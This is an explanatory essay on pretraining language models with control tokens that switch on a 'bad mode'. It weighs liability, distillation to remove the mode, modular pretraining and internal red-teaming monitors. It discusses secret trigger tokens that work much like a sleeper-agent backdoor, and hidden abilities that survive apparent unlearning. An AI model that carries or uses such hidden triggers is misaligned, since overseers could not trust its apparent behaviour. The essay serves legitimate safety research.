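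A reply to the first comment agreed that releasing the weights of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise, since criminals could turn the tag on. It added that reproducing a particular misbehaviour on demand can help researchers test safety measures, if they keep the model carefully contained. For release, it suggested distilling the model into one that behaves as if the tag were permanently off.

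Dearnaley suggested reducing the risk of the switch by permanently disabling the behaviours that almost nobody should ever want and leaving the rest switchable. Deciding which behaviours to disable is difficult because people want crime fiction and help with criminology, and a model capable enough to provide these can also simulate a criminal mastermind.

Dearnaley still considered the general approach a major advance in the 2025 post *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, which discusses the work of Maini and colleagues. The post describes the approach as pretraining on many clearly marked examples of good behaviour and then prompting for it. A developer could do that without a tag for bad text.

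### The asset argument

The argument for keeping the mode has three premises:

1. A model must know bad text to handle it well.
2. A retained mode supplies that knowledge better than a separate model would.
3. The benefit survives the safeguards on the token.

Lee and colleagues state the first premise strongly, writing that a model "must be taught the responses it must refuse". Work on toxicity supports a weaker version. Li and colleagues added 4chan text to pretraining and compared a model trained on clean text with one whose data was 10% toxic. The clean model scored 41.4 and 31.2 on two measures of toxicity, and the second scored 49.5 and 46.1. A prompt meant to reduce toxicity lowered the second model's scores to 29.1 and 24.8, below the clean model's scores without any intervention.

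The best counterexample is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where a model trained with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to distinguish tokens it had been trained on from tokens it hadn't.

That shortcut has limits. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The shortcut also doesn't help with toxicity, where the words are familiar, or with fine distinctions within medicine. The first premise is therefore plausible for toxicity and for fine distinctions within a subject, but false for refusing a whole subject.

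A model that needs knowledge of bad text can gain it without a token-gated bad mode. The models trained on 4chan text had no control tokens, and a separate classifier can also learn from bad text.

A commenter asked Dearnaley how tagging improves on classifying the model's output and penalising deceit. Dearnaley replied that developers should probably do both, and gave several advantages of tagging:

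- The classifier only has to catch people who wrote in the past, who have no reason to adapt to it. Training a model against a classifier could teach it subtler deceit.
- Detection should improve as models grow, a point that Xhonneux and colleagues also make.
- A developer can run the finished model over a sample of its training text and compare the tags it predicts with the original labels. The differences may reveal errors or inconsistencies in the labelling.

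The first point is an advantage over penalising the model, but not over a separate classifier that only blocks bad output, since blocking doesn't train the model. Better detection in larger models is a stronger reason for a built-in detector, but it is still a prediction. Dearnaley describes the whole proposal as a research avenue that still needs testing.

A provider can keep the benefit of the warning by blocking the bad token, but not by deleting the token or training a new model without it.

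### Distilling a model without the bad mode

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher. For a conditionally trained teacher π and a student s, the developer would minimise the average of

KL( π(· | good token, text) ‖ s(· | text) )

The student never receives the bad token, so it gets no direct lesson in what the teacher does after it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a similar experiment with teachers that had no control tokens. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They then fine-tuned this model to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. It matched them almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model can therefore behave almost exactly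 as if it lacked an ability and still retain it. When they trained a randomly initialised network on the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

They then used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the result depended on the teacher. When the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division, one teacher still solved 6.8% of those problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the student of a teacher that solved 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems.

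Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version damages the teacher's own weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. At α = 0 the teacher is unchanged, and at α = 1 only noise is left. More damage makes the removal more robust but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the compute of retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

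The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning, but the score on a broad set of exam questions was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs. Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest that they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation might work less well with a conditionally trained teacher, because the good mode still produces some bad text and the student would learn to imitate it. If the distillation text contains abusive passages, the teacher may predict more abuse even when given the good token. A student without the criminality mode would also be bad at writing crime fiction, according to the discussion of Dearnaley's proposal.

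### A closed service

The liability argument is weakest for a closed service, because the provider controls who can use the token to reach the bad mode. Detection still works when the token is blocked.

Dearnaley adds a commercial reason to keep some modes. By changing the permitted tags, a provider could use one model to serve both a company that never wants sexual content from its assistant and a novelist who asks for it. Dearnaley expects this flexibility to make open models without safety training much less appealing, and so to make AI easier to govern. The argument seems more plausible for fiction than for weapons, because few customers have a good reason to need a weapons mode.

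The remaining risk comes from triggers in ordinary text, software faults and theft of the weights. Each matters much more for knowledge of dangerous biology than for toxicity.

### An open-weight release

When a model's weights are public, anyone can reach the bad mode by supplying the token. The third premise of the asset argument also fails, because a user who wants harmful output can ignore the warning or delete the software that reads it. An honest company that runs the model would still benefit from the detector, but it could use a separate classifier instead.

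The decision then depends on how much the mode adds and how much effort it takes to remove. Removing the bad mode from the 2023 toxicity model may not be worth much effort. Token Inoculation alone would be a poor choice for a model whose weights will be released. A developer planning such a release has good reason to filter hazardous material before pretraining, or to distil a model without the bad mode and then test whether the mode is gone.

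### An internal red-teaming model or monitor

An internal model used for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) needs the bad mode, because it has to write bad text as well as recognise it.

Si and colleagues built their negative mode for red-teaming. They say red-teaming usually relies on external agents or separate unaligned models, which make a system more complex and more expensive to run. They suggest developers could work backwards from the negative answers to find attack prompts that expose a model's weaknesses.

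They also answer the charge that they have built a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a hidden trigger makes it harmful. They describe their tokens as explicit instructions for secure, auditable environments. But they also call the switching "stealthy" and keep the tokens secret from users. Technically, a secret string that turns on harmful behaviour works much like a backdoor, whatever its maker intended. Their reply is convincing for a model used only inside the company, because the staff know about the mode and can audit its use. It's less convincing if the public service runs on the same weights.

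The negative mode may also be a poor stand-in for a real attacker, since almost a third of its answers were still positive. A red team that relied on it alone could miss attacks that a less restrained model would find.

A monitor only has to score text written by another model. It can do this by comparing how probable the text is in its good and bad modes, without sending its own output to a user.

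### A separate, restricted model

A developer who wants a bad mode for red-teaming and monitoring can keep it in a second model that only approved staff or customers can use, so the deployed model doesn't need to have it. One version of this is to serve separately trained models with different abilities to different users, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes as a gold standard for access control.

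Training several models costs more than adding a token. The paper therefore proposes GRAM, which trains one model with a removable module for each sensitive capability. With a module removed, the model resisted malicious fine-tuning on the module's subject about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and much better than a model that underwent unlearning after training. With all its modules in place, the model performed nearly as well on general text as one trained normally on all the data. These experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

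Like filtering, GRAM is probably better suited to knowledge of a particular subject than to toxicity. It also requires the developer to decide before pretraining which capabilities may need restricting.

A developer who already has a conditionally trained model could keep it as an internal monitor and deploy a student distilled from its good mode. The monitor could still compute the bad token's probability as the student generates text, but this would require running both models. The advantage is that if the deployed weights leaked, they wouldn't include the bad token or, if the distillation had worked, the bad mode.
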